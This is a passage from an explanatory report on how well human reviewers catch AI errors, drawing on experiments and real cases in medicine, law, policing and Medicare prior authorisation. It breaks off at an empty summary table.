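The order seems to have affected deference more. The researchers classed participants as deferential if the AI had also got right every case they got right. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by about eight percentage points among the public, though after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. Among physicians who saw a written explanation, the share rose by 19 points. Xu, Hu and colleagues call the results "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

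That claim is too strong. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, and the AI was wrong on only two or three of the 12 cases each of them saw. A physician with that accuracy who never looked at the AI's suggestions would still have a 70 to 80% chance of getting all of those two or three cases wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. Seeing the AI first may still increase deference, but this measure can't show by how much. The physicians' low accuracy on their own also weakens the finding that they resisted bad advice, because bad advice could not have lowered it much.

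Other experiments show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer is not enough protection. The general practitioners and radiographers described earlier did this, and some still changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Deciding first also takes nearly as much work as an independent reading, so an organisation that requires this may do better to keep the first answer and have a second person settle any disagreement with the AI.

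### When explanations help

An explanation helps a reviewer if it points to something they can check, such as the line of an invoice where the AI found the total. But a fluent explanation can also persuade them to accept a wrong answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared four displays, which paired the AI's prediction with its confidence, a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

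When the AI was right, the public's accuracy rose by 8.6 points with the prediction alone and by 13.4 points with the written explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 points with the written explanation. Heatmaps and similar images had effects in between. The written explanation made both the gain and the loss about one and a half times as large, as one would expect if it only led people to follow the AI more.

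The AI was right on ten of every 12 images, so following it more often was a good strategy on average. The written explanation improved the public's overall accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. On these figures, the explanation gives better overall accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But human review is meant to catch the AI's errors, and the explanation makes people worse at that.

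For physicians, by contrast, the bare prediction raised accuracy by about 26 points and the written explanation by about 18. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with no explanation, but this difference could be due to chance. The written explanations did appear to bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy than when they worked alone, which could help them recognize when to ask for a second opinion.

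Specialists may benefit from explanations that use features they already know how to judge. In a 2025 experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the same kind of AI without explanations. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions, however many there are of each.) The gain was small, and the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on average.

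Showing reviewers sources may help more than showing them explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, while sources encouraged them to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. This makes sense, because a reviewer can compare a claim with its source without relying on the AI's reasoning. A lawyer who opens a cited judgment can see whether it supports the argument, however well the AI presents it. But opening a source takes time, and a reviewer in a hurry may be reassured just by seeing a citation.

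The same paper cites evidence that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduce over-reliance, depending on the wording. These phrases improve checking only if the AI uses them more often when it is wrong. If it hedges every answer equally, they are just another general warning.

### Planted errors as a routine check

Airport security services already use a method called threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and the screener finds out immediately whether they caught it. An office could similarly add documents with known mistakes to a reviewer's queue. This would measure the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, and might also keep them alert by making errors less rare.

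The mammography study gives some reason to expect the second benefit, because its radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancers were common. But if rarity mostly affects people's willingness to report a target, as Caruso and colleagues found, planted errors will make reviewers catch more real errors and also overcorrect more.

In the earlier example, an AI gets 50 of 10,000 documents wrong. Adding about 365 documents with planted errors would raise the share of wrong documents from 0.5% to 4%, and checking the added documents would take about 12 hours at two minutes each. Suppose reviewers then need less evidence to change a document, so their catch rate rises from 40% to 60% and their overcorrection rate from 0.23% to 1%. They would catch ten more of the AI's own errors but spoil about 77 more correct documents. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about eight times as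 harmful as an overcorrection.

Airports can easily accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, because searching a bag usually takes a few minutes and a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people. The same reasoning applies to AI review when a flag leads to a second look, such as a pharmacist phoning the doctor about a dose, but it applies poorly when reviewers rewrite the document themselves and nobody checks the change.

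Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement, provided there are enough of them. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Most offices will therefore learn more about a team's catch rate than about any one person's. The result also depends on which errors the manager plants. In the emissions experiment, the catch rate would have been 82% with only swapped digits and 31% with only breaches of the reporting rules.

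Planted errors may put staff off a good AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it to earn 50 cents. Those who saw one failure offered 27 cents on average, and those who saw five offered 21. These participants thought the failures were typical of the tool, so telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted should reduce the problem. A manager also needs to make sure that every planted error is removed before the document reaches a customer.

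Planting a few errors at the start of the job probably won't help reviewers catch later ones. In the emissions experiment, people who began with three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors than people who began with three correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that future studies spread the planted errors throughout the task.

### Catching more errors or just rejecting more advice

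To tell whether a remedy makes people check better or just makes them more suspicious, researchers have to measure how often people reject both wrong and right advice. The table compares people without and with each remedy. For the workshop, "advice" means the suggested questions, which were either incomplete or complete.

| Remedy | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, second experiment (Vicente and Matute) | about 70% → 83% | 1–2% in both groups |
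| General warning, third experiment (Vicente and Matute) | 65% → 68% | about 1% in both groups |
| Four-minute lesson (Puppart and Aru) | 44% → 51% | 19% → 37% |
| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | 33% → 49% | 21% → 26% |
| Having to enter the right value (Beck and colleagues) | Fell | Fell |
| Written explanation for the public (Xu, Hu and colleagues) | Fell | Fell |

The four-minute lesson mostly made students more suspicious of the AI's suggestions. With the lesson, they rejected wrong suggestions only about 14 percentage points more often than right ones, compared with 25 points without it. Having to enter the right value and reading a written explanation instead made people accept more of the AI's output, whether or not it was correct.

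The workshop and the warning in the second experiment come closest to raising the catch rate without much overcorrection. But the warning's success did not replicate, and the difference between the workshop's effects on incomplete and complete questions could be due to chance. Sources and explanations in a specialist's own terms are also promising, because they give the reviewer something to check the output against.

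An employer who tests the four-minute lesson only on planted errors would see the catch rate rise by seven points and might well adopt it. Adding correct outputs to the test and counting how many of them reviewers change would reveal the lesson's drawback.

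## Studies of human review in systems already in use

In August 2016, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using software that gave each reported family a risk score. A technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study whether staff followed the wrong scores. The study is several years old and concerns a statistical model rather than generative AI, but it is probably the clearest evidence that people can resist a faulty system in their own jobs.

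### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The worker can use the caller's account and county records about the family, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. These records contain hundreds of items, so the software condensed them into a score from 1 to 20. It estimated how likely each child was to be removed from the home and how likely the child was to be reported again, and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, but the worker could still decide against it with a supervisor's approval.

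The fault was in the database queries, which sometimes returned zero for things that were in the records. The software could therefore score a family with a long welfare history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart. The analysis covers 11,802 reports. It excludes reports that the law required the county to investigate, such as those of sexual abuse, and reports about families already under investigation, because the worker had no decision to make.

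The workers treated families with similar displayed scores differently, so they were not simply following the score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated about the same share whatever the displayed score was, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

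The workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake. The 66% includes the mistakes, so the gap between rightly and wrongly marked cases was somewhat more than nine points. Outside the highest range of scores, the workers showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates. A needless investigation can harm a family too, and it takes up an investigator's time. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had no staff for more.

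The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the workers chose well. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family should receive services. Where the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers investigated about 60% of the reports whose score was too low, and more than half of those investigations led to services. They investigated about 30% of the other reports, and 15% of those investigations led to services. If they had investigated only 30% of the reports whose score was too low, up to half of the families who got services after those reports might have gone without.

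De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The fault affected only the score, so workers could still see the correct information in the records. They had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret those records. They were also free to disagree with the score, although they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. They were much better placed than the Swiss students who adjusted a model's predictions with only the facts the model had used. But the second reason may not last, because staff hired after the tool arrived would never have done the job without a score.

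### Whether the workers noticed the errors

None of this shows that the workers realised a score was wrong. A worker who ignored the score and read the records would produce much the same pattern, since families with a higher correct score tend to have more worrying records. The workers weren't ignoring the tool altogether. When the county introduced it, the share of families investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those whose recalculated scores were high enough for a mandatory investigation. The workers may have given some weight to the score and more to their own reading of the records, without suspecting that any particular score was wrong.

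Whether the worker noticed the error or just relied on better information matters to the organisation, though not to the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have detected the fault if the software had displayed the inputs behind each score, which implies that they did not detect it. The workers compensated for many individual errors without discovering the common cause, so a county that relied on them to say when to switch the software off would have kept it running.

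The researchers also couldn't assign wrong scores at random, as they would have in an experiment. They recalculated the scores from records that could have changed after the worker's decision. Suppose an investigation led the county to name a different adult as the suspected abuser, and that adult had a criminal record. The recalculated score might then be higher than the displayed one because of the investigation, and the worker would seem to have spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected the scores less than the fault did, which seems plausible, but the changes could still explain some of the gap between 60% and 30%.

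Workers investigated families who should have had a high score but were shown with a low one about as often as families with correct scores. This is slightly puzzling, because if high scores caused the rise from 58% to 71%, the rate for the wrongly scored families should have stayed near 58%. The tool may have made workers read all records more carefully, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

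Letting people overrule scores has sometimes had worse results outside Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. They found no comparable problem in Allegheny County. They also cite research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. Those judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, were best at correcting scores that were too low. Whether reviewers resist an error seems to depend partly on which mistake they fear more.

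### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, which included about 106,000 women in Sweden's national screening programme, gives stronger evidence about a whole system than the Allegheny study. It randomly assigned which women's mammograms radiologists would read with AI, whereas the Allegheny study depended on an accident. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the main results in *The Lancet* in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

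Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave every mammogram a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. It never cleared a woman by itself, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

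The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues with the detection figures in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026.

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
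| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists also did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. If every woman in the other group had two readings, women in the AI group had about 1.12 each, so roughly 12% of their mammograms went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, are the closest of these measures to harm, because they include the ones that screening missed. The difference in the table could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. But the researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable, and the whole interval is below that limit. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were relatively large (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present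 these only as descriptive comparisons.

The benefit to women is less certain than the rise in detection. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening without AI. Finding them early may have spared some women serious illness, while others may have had slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed them. The share of cancers found at screening rises in both cases.

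### What the radiologists added

The Swedish trial is good evidence for the combined system. It suggests that a clinic can drop the second human reading for most mammograms if AI sorts them, with no apparent loss of safety. This is useful because a second reader is expensive and often misses the same things as the first.

But the trial can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone. The AI may have pointed out cancers that the radiologists would have missed, or the radiologists may have found cancers in mammograms that the AI had scored low. The AI may also have been able to find just as many cancers by itself, with the radiologists mainly dismissing false alarms. Any of these would produce more detected cancers than two radiologists working without AI, and a hospital would want to know which is true when deciding whether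 it still needs the remaining radiologist.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, gives a better indication of what a radiologist adds to the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. The ratio of these figures suggests that adding a radiologist to the AI increased detection by about 6%. This estimate is rough because the figures' confidence intervals overlap, and it leaves out false alarms. In a Korean screening programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support was associated with 13.8% more detected cancers and no significant change in how many women were called back. This comparison isolates the AI's help to the radiologist better than the Swedish trial did, but it doesn't measure the effect of the radiologist's corrections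 to the AI.

A human reader could matter most for cancers that the AI scores as lower risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in data from Norway, the version of the AI used in Sweden gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. The other 12.9% would have gone to a single radiologist, with a score that suggested lower risk. If that share also held in Sweden, the radiologists found slightly less than one cancer in every 1,000 mammograms scored 1 to 9, compared with more than six in 1,000 overall. People tend to miss targets this rare. A newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers, which would leave even fewer for the single reader to find.

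The AI and the radiologists also seem to make different mistakes. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 45% of the interval cancers in Norway, which had not been detected at screening. Not all of them will have been visible on the mammogram, and many healthy women also get a score of 10, so a radiologist couldn't call back everyone with that score. Still, this is a good reason to send mammograms with that score to a second reader.

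### Discharge summaries from an emergency department

To measure a catch rate in everyday work, researchers need to compare the AI's draft with the final document and with the facts. A trial posted in October 2026 on medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, did this for children leaving an emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model for a doctor to review. The analysis covers 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

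Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), which looks diligent. How well they caught errors depended on the kind:

- They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the AI had added without support in the records (82%).
- They corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the AI had spelled out wrongly (27%).

With so few errors, the true rates could plausibly be from about 60% to 95% for the unsupported statements and from 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, although errors in the same document or by the same doctor may not be independent. The emissions experiment showed a similar gap between swapped digits and errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules.

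Doctors probably notice an invented symptom or test because they have just seen the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something that really is in the record, and it usually sounds medical, so a doctor in a hurry has little reason to question it. If this is right, telling doctors to be more careful is a poor remedy. It would be easier to have the software leave abbreviations as they are, or expand them only from a hospital-approved list.

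The headline of Yesil's article is accurate but leaves out the more reassuring results. Doctors removed 24 of these 44 errors, and none of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the assessors rated as seriously consequential. Families understood the documents about equally well in both groups. However, the absence of serious errors is due to the review only if some of the drafts contained them. Finding none in 58 AI-drafted records is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would mean many serious errors in a busy emergency department. The trial did not follow the children's health after they went home.

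Discharge summaries written by people also contain mistakes, so errors in reviewed AI drafts don't by themselves show that patients are worse off. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays. Half had a summary drafted by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and half kept the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who didn't know which was which would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

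This is a useful baseline, though surprisingly low for the clinicians. But the doctors were judging whether a document was fit to sign, and the same kind of judgement failed to catch most of the wrong abbreviations in the emergency department. A fluent, well-organised summary with a plausible mistake may be rated higher in such a test than a hasty but correct one. The study supports using AI to write the drafts more strongly than it supports relying on the doctors who sign them to catch the errors.

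### What doctors change in AI-written notes

Hospitals have much more data on edits to the notes that AI scribes write, because software can automatically compare each draft with the signed version. The University of California, Irvine, study *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 713 edits by 73 clinicians between September 2024 and August 2025. About 40% of the edits involved tests, procedures or orders for them, 27% involved medication and 26% involved a diagnosis, with some edits falling into more than one of these categories. Only 7% replaced everyday words with medical terms or the reverse.

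Some of the edits probably prevented harm. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. In another, after a blood test came back negative, a clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction. Clinicians also made the AI's claims less definite, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to".

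The researchers did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, so they can't say what share of the errors clinicians caught or how often an edit made a note worse. They also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so they can't say how often clinicians signed a faulty draft unchanged. Many of the edits may not be corrections, since *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians at the same university mainly shortened and reorganised wordy drafts.

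The pilot at the University of California, Davis, gives another reason not to judge review by the amount of editing. On average, one physician changed 1.9% of the words in the AI's notes and another changed 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, yet they gave all 26 drafts they graded a perfect quality score. Family doctors changed a median of only 8%, although some of the drafts they graded had serious faults. The numbers are small and the graded notes were not necessarily the ones with editing data, but the results suggest that differences in editing between departments reflect writing habits more than vigilance.

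If potentially serious errors were as common in the drafts of all 7,545 notes as in the drafts that Taylor and colleagues had physicians grade (5.3%), about 400 drafts contained one. If reviewers caught 82% of these errors, the rate for unsupported statements in the emergency department, about 70 notes would still contain one after review. If they caught 27%, the rate for abbreviations, about 290 would. The pilot didn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

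Results are more encouraging for older speech-recognition software. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. But speech-recognition errors often leave a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas an AI scribe's sentences read well even when they are wrong. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of an AI scribe's errors.

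Omissions were the most common fault in the Davis drafts, and they are probably the hardest errors to catch in such notes because the reviewer has to remember something that isn't on the page. Reviewing the draft straight after the visit should help, since the doctor can still recall what the patient said. Some clinicians avoid part of the problem by using the AI only for the sections of a note where they consider it reliable, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. This leaves less AI text to check, but it also saves less time.

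To measure what share of an AI scribe's errors doctors catch, researchers need a record of what was said, the AI's unedited draft and the signed note. An emergency department in Melbourne collected all three over 28 days in 2025 for *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should also follow errors after the doctor signs. If a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that anyone discussed it. If it contains a wrong dose, later medication lists may repeat it, and other AI tools may use the note as a source. Somebody may correct the error later, but researchers who stop at the signed note can't tell whether that happened before the error affected the patient's treatment.

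## Cases in which AI errors passed human review

Case reports can show how an error got past reviewers, but not how often this happens. If a firm's lawyers find 99 of 100 false citations before filing, the one they miss may make the news, but nobody outside the firm hears about the rest. Errors that nobody notices also go unreported. The known cases are therefore mostly errors that somebody found late and had a reason to publicise, and such cases would exist whether review usually works or usually fails.

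### An emergency motion with invented citations

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm with more than 900 lawyers, filed an emergency motion in which AI had made up some of the legal citations. The firm filed it in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, part of a Cambodian conglomerate. The liquidators wanted temporary orders quickly, some of them before the other side could respond.

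Sullivan & Cromwell had two checks that should have caught the AI's errors. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, described both in a letter to the judge (*In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026). The first is a requirement that lawyers independently verify everything AI produces. They get access to AI only after two training modules that tell them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion did not follow these rules. The second is a general review of legal citations, which missed the AI's errors and others that people seem to have made.

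Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors. Carrier Management reports that it was representing a group of objecting debtors. According to Legal Cheek (2026), Boies Schiller told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Dietderich learned of the problem on the evening of 16 April, phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologise, and wrote to the judge on 18 April, when his firm was about to file a corrected version. Correction took nine days, which is long for an emergency motion.

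Opposing lawyers are good reviewers in some ways, because they gain from finding an error and have no reason to assume that a colleague has already checked. But a firm can't rely on them to catch its errors, because a judge may grant an emergency order before any opponent has read the motion, and many opponents can't afford to look up every citation.

Dietderich did not explain why the citation review failed. The reviewers may have been in a hurry, or may have assumed that the drafter had verified the AI's work. The corrections suggest that they may also have checked only whether each case existed. The corrections cover 21 paragraphs of the motion, and many concern the page numbers, dates or quoted words of real cases, which such a check would miss. Finding these errors means opening the judgment and reading the cited page, which takes much longer.

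The firm then re-read its other filings in the case and listed corrections to another 21 paragraphs, which it believes had nothing to do with AI. Most fix minor errors, such as a wrong paragraph number, but one replaces the titles of reports by the United Nations human rights office and Amnesty International. If the firm is right, its review was already missing ordinary mistakes, and AI added more serious ones. However, the letter is the firm's own account, and the firm has good reason to describe its rules as sound and the breach as an exception.

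### What a count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is the usual source on how common such filings are. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It had held about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so the count tripled in a little over nine months.

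Charlotin's database includes a case if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on material the AI made up, usually a false citation. It also includes some decisions involving alleged but unconfirmed AI use. It leaves out false citations that no court mentions, and courts do overlook some. In one Kansas case, the court did not establish whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin's checking software found at least two examples.

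Vaquill counted 885 US cases in which the person responsible had no lawyer and 587 that involved a lawyer. People representing themselves usually have no colleague to check their work and may not know how to look up a case, so their cases are weak evidence about human review in organisations. The cases involving lawyers are more relevant, because a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its accuracy. There were 14 of these in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

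These figures show that false citations get past lawyers fairly regularly, but they don't give an error rate. Calculating one would require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody knows, and the share of false citations that courts notice, which has probably changed. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 1% contain a false citation, and courts notice and write about a tenth of those. Then the database gains ten cases. The next year lawyers file 100,000, only 0.5% contain a false citation, and courts, now alert to the problem, notice and write about 40% of those. The database gains 200 cases, 20 times as many, although the error rate has halved.

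UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools. These rates measure errors in the tools' output before a lawyer reviews it, so they don't show how often errors pass review.

Counts from different trackers aren't comparable. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

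### False citations in a judge's order

In a Georgia murder case, false citations got past both a prosecutor and the trial judge. Hannah Payne, sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. According to *Payne v. State*, the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion (Land, 2026), the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft briefs opposing the request and a proposed order for the judge, and did not verify the citations. On 12 September 2025 the trial court refused the new trial in an order that Leslie had largely prepared. The order cited cases that do not exist and others that do not support the point they were cited for.

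The errors went uncorrected for six months. Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* reports that Georgia Supreme Court Justice Nels Peterson raised them at a hearing on 18 March 2026. Leslie, the prosecutor, replied that she did not believe the citations had been in her version of the order, which she said had been revised. Nine days later, she acknowledged using AI for the briefs and the proposed order.

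Even under this much scrutiny, the check was incomplete. The Supreme Court had listed nine bad citations in the trial court's order. Leslie went back through her trial-court briefs and found 12 more. The justices then found at least one in the trial court's order that neither list included. Leslie also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI in this case. The Supreme Court's opinion includes an admission of AI use by Leslie, the prosecutor, but no finding that the judge used it. The judge is better described as a reviewer who approved a faulty draft. The draft probably looked more trustworthy coming from an experienced prosecutor than it would have coming straight from a chatbot, and the judge may not have known that AI had written any of it.

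The Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and cancelled the trial court's order. It told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had drafted. Payne's request, refused in September 2025, was therefore undecided again in May 2026. Leslie argued that the bad citations did not make the ruling wrong, and the Supreme Court did not settle that question. The known harm is delay and wasted work, and there may be no other harm.

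Two justices dissented from the court's decision to also admonish the district attorney's office, partly because a district attorney has to be able to rely on her staff. Any large office depends on such reliance, but it also lets an unchecked error pass from one level to the next.

### A line-up after a facial-recognition match

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. They arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. Kashmir Hill described the case that June in her New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*.

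An examiner at the Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial-recognition software, which returned Williams's driving-licence photo as a possible match. The report stated in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and did not justify an arrest. The Detroit police were supposed to find other evidence. They showed a line-up of six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor for the shop, who picked him out. But the contractor had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video.

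The line-up added almost no new information, although it looked like a second check. The software searches millions of photos for a face that resembles the one in the video, so whoever it picks will tend to look like the thief, guilty or not. Asking somebody which of six faces looks most like the thief mostly repeats the software's comparison. Finding out where Williams had been on the day of the theft would have tested the match properly. Williams exposed the error himself during questioning, by holding the still next to his own face. The police had held him for about 30 hours.

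More accurate software wouldn't remove this problem. When the real thief's photo isn't in the collection, a better search of a larger collection will find closer lookalikes, which are harder for a witness to reject.

The county prosecutor's office dropped the case and apologised. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, blamed poor detective work rather than the software. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest people solely because of a facial-recognition match, or because of a line-up held directly after one. The second rule matters more here because the officers could say they had not relied on the match alone.

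### The dispute over Medicare denials

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there who want to be sure Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, now have to ask first. Private companies use AI to evaluate the requests. Unlike in the other cases, it is still disputed whether human review works here.

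The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the WISeR model, requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial, but approvals can be automatic. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS also audits the companies, can cut their pay or remove them for inaccurate decisions, and does not pay them for denials that patients overturn on appeal. Focusing clinicians on denials makes sense if wrongly refusing a treatment is usually worse than wrongly paying for one.

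The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, doubts that this is enough and sued for the agency's records. EFF (2026) found that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they lose income when one of their clinicians overrules a denial. Low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5% to 10%. According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), EFF also questions whether the reviewers have enough time and authority to override the AI. CMS says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay.

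A large number of denials doesn't prove that reviewers are letting AI errors through. CMS chose these treatments because it thinks doctors often provide them unnecessarily, and early requests may have lacked the right paperwork. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, about 62% of requests are approved on the first submission and 84% after physician review. Physician review therefore approves more than half of the requests that were not approved at first (22 of every 38). The physicians are evidently not just confirming whatever comes to them, although some of those approvals may have followed new documents from the patient's doctor. The figures also don't show how many of the remaining 16% deserved approval.

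Other evidence suggests that some reviewers aren't reading the records. In HMP Global Learning Network's *The Human Cost of Automated Denials*, a wound-care team describes repeated denials for missing information that was clearly in the patient's chart. A clinician who opened the chart should easily catch such an error. But the team is describing its own cases, and CMS suspects fraud and waste in wound care.

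CMS also had concerns. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes letters it sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. It told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters, but said the fault was technical and did not affect clinical review. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

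Much of the reported harm comes from delay, which can happen even when every decision is right. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In Washington, 16 hospitals surveyed in April said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Doctors there still complained in March that patients in pain had been waiting weeks for an answer. The Miami Herald reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called the delays "unacceptable", while his department continued to defend the programme's aim of reducing waste.

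To find out whether the review works, CMS could publish how long clinicians spend on each proposed denial and how often they overrule one. It could also have independent clinicians decide a random sample of the same requests without seeing the first answer. When Think Global Health asked the companies about denials, two referred the questions to CMS. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington wants a human reviewer to explain each denial in writing. That might make it harder to approve a denial without reading the file, unless the reviewer lets the AI write the explanation.

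### Why the checks failed

The same case can involve several failures, so the table lists each check separately.

| Check | Likely cause of failure | Who raised the problem |
|---|---|---|
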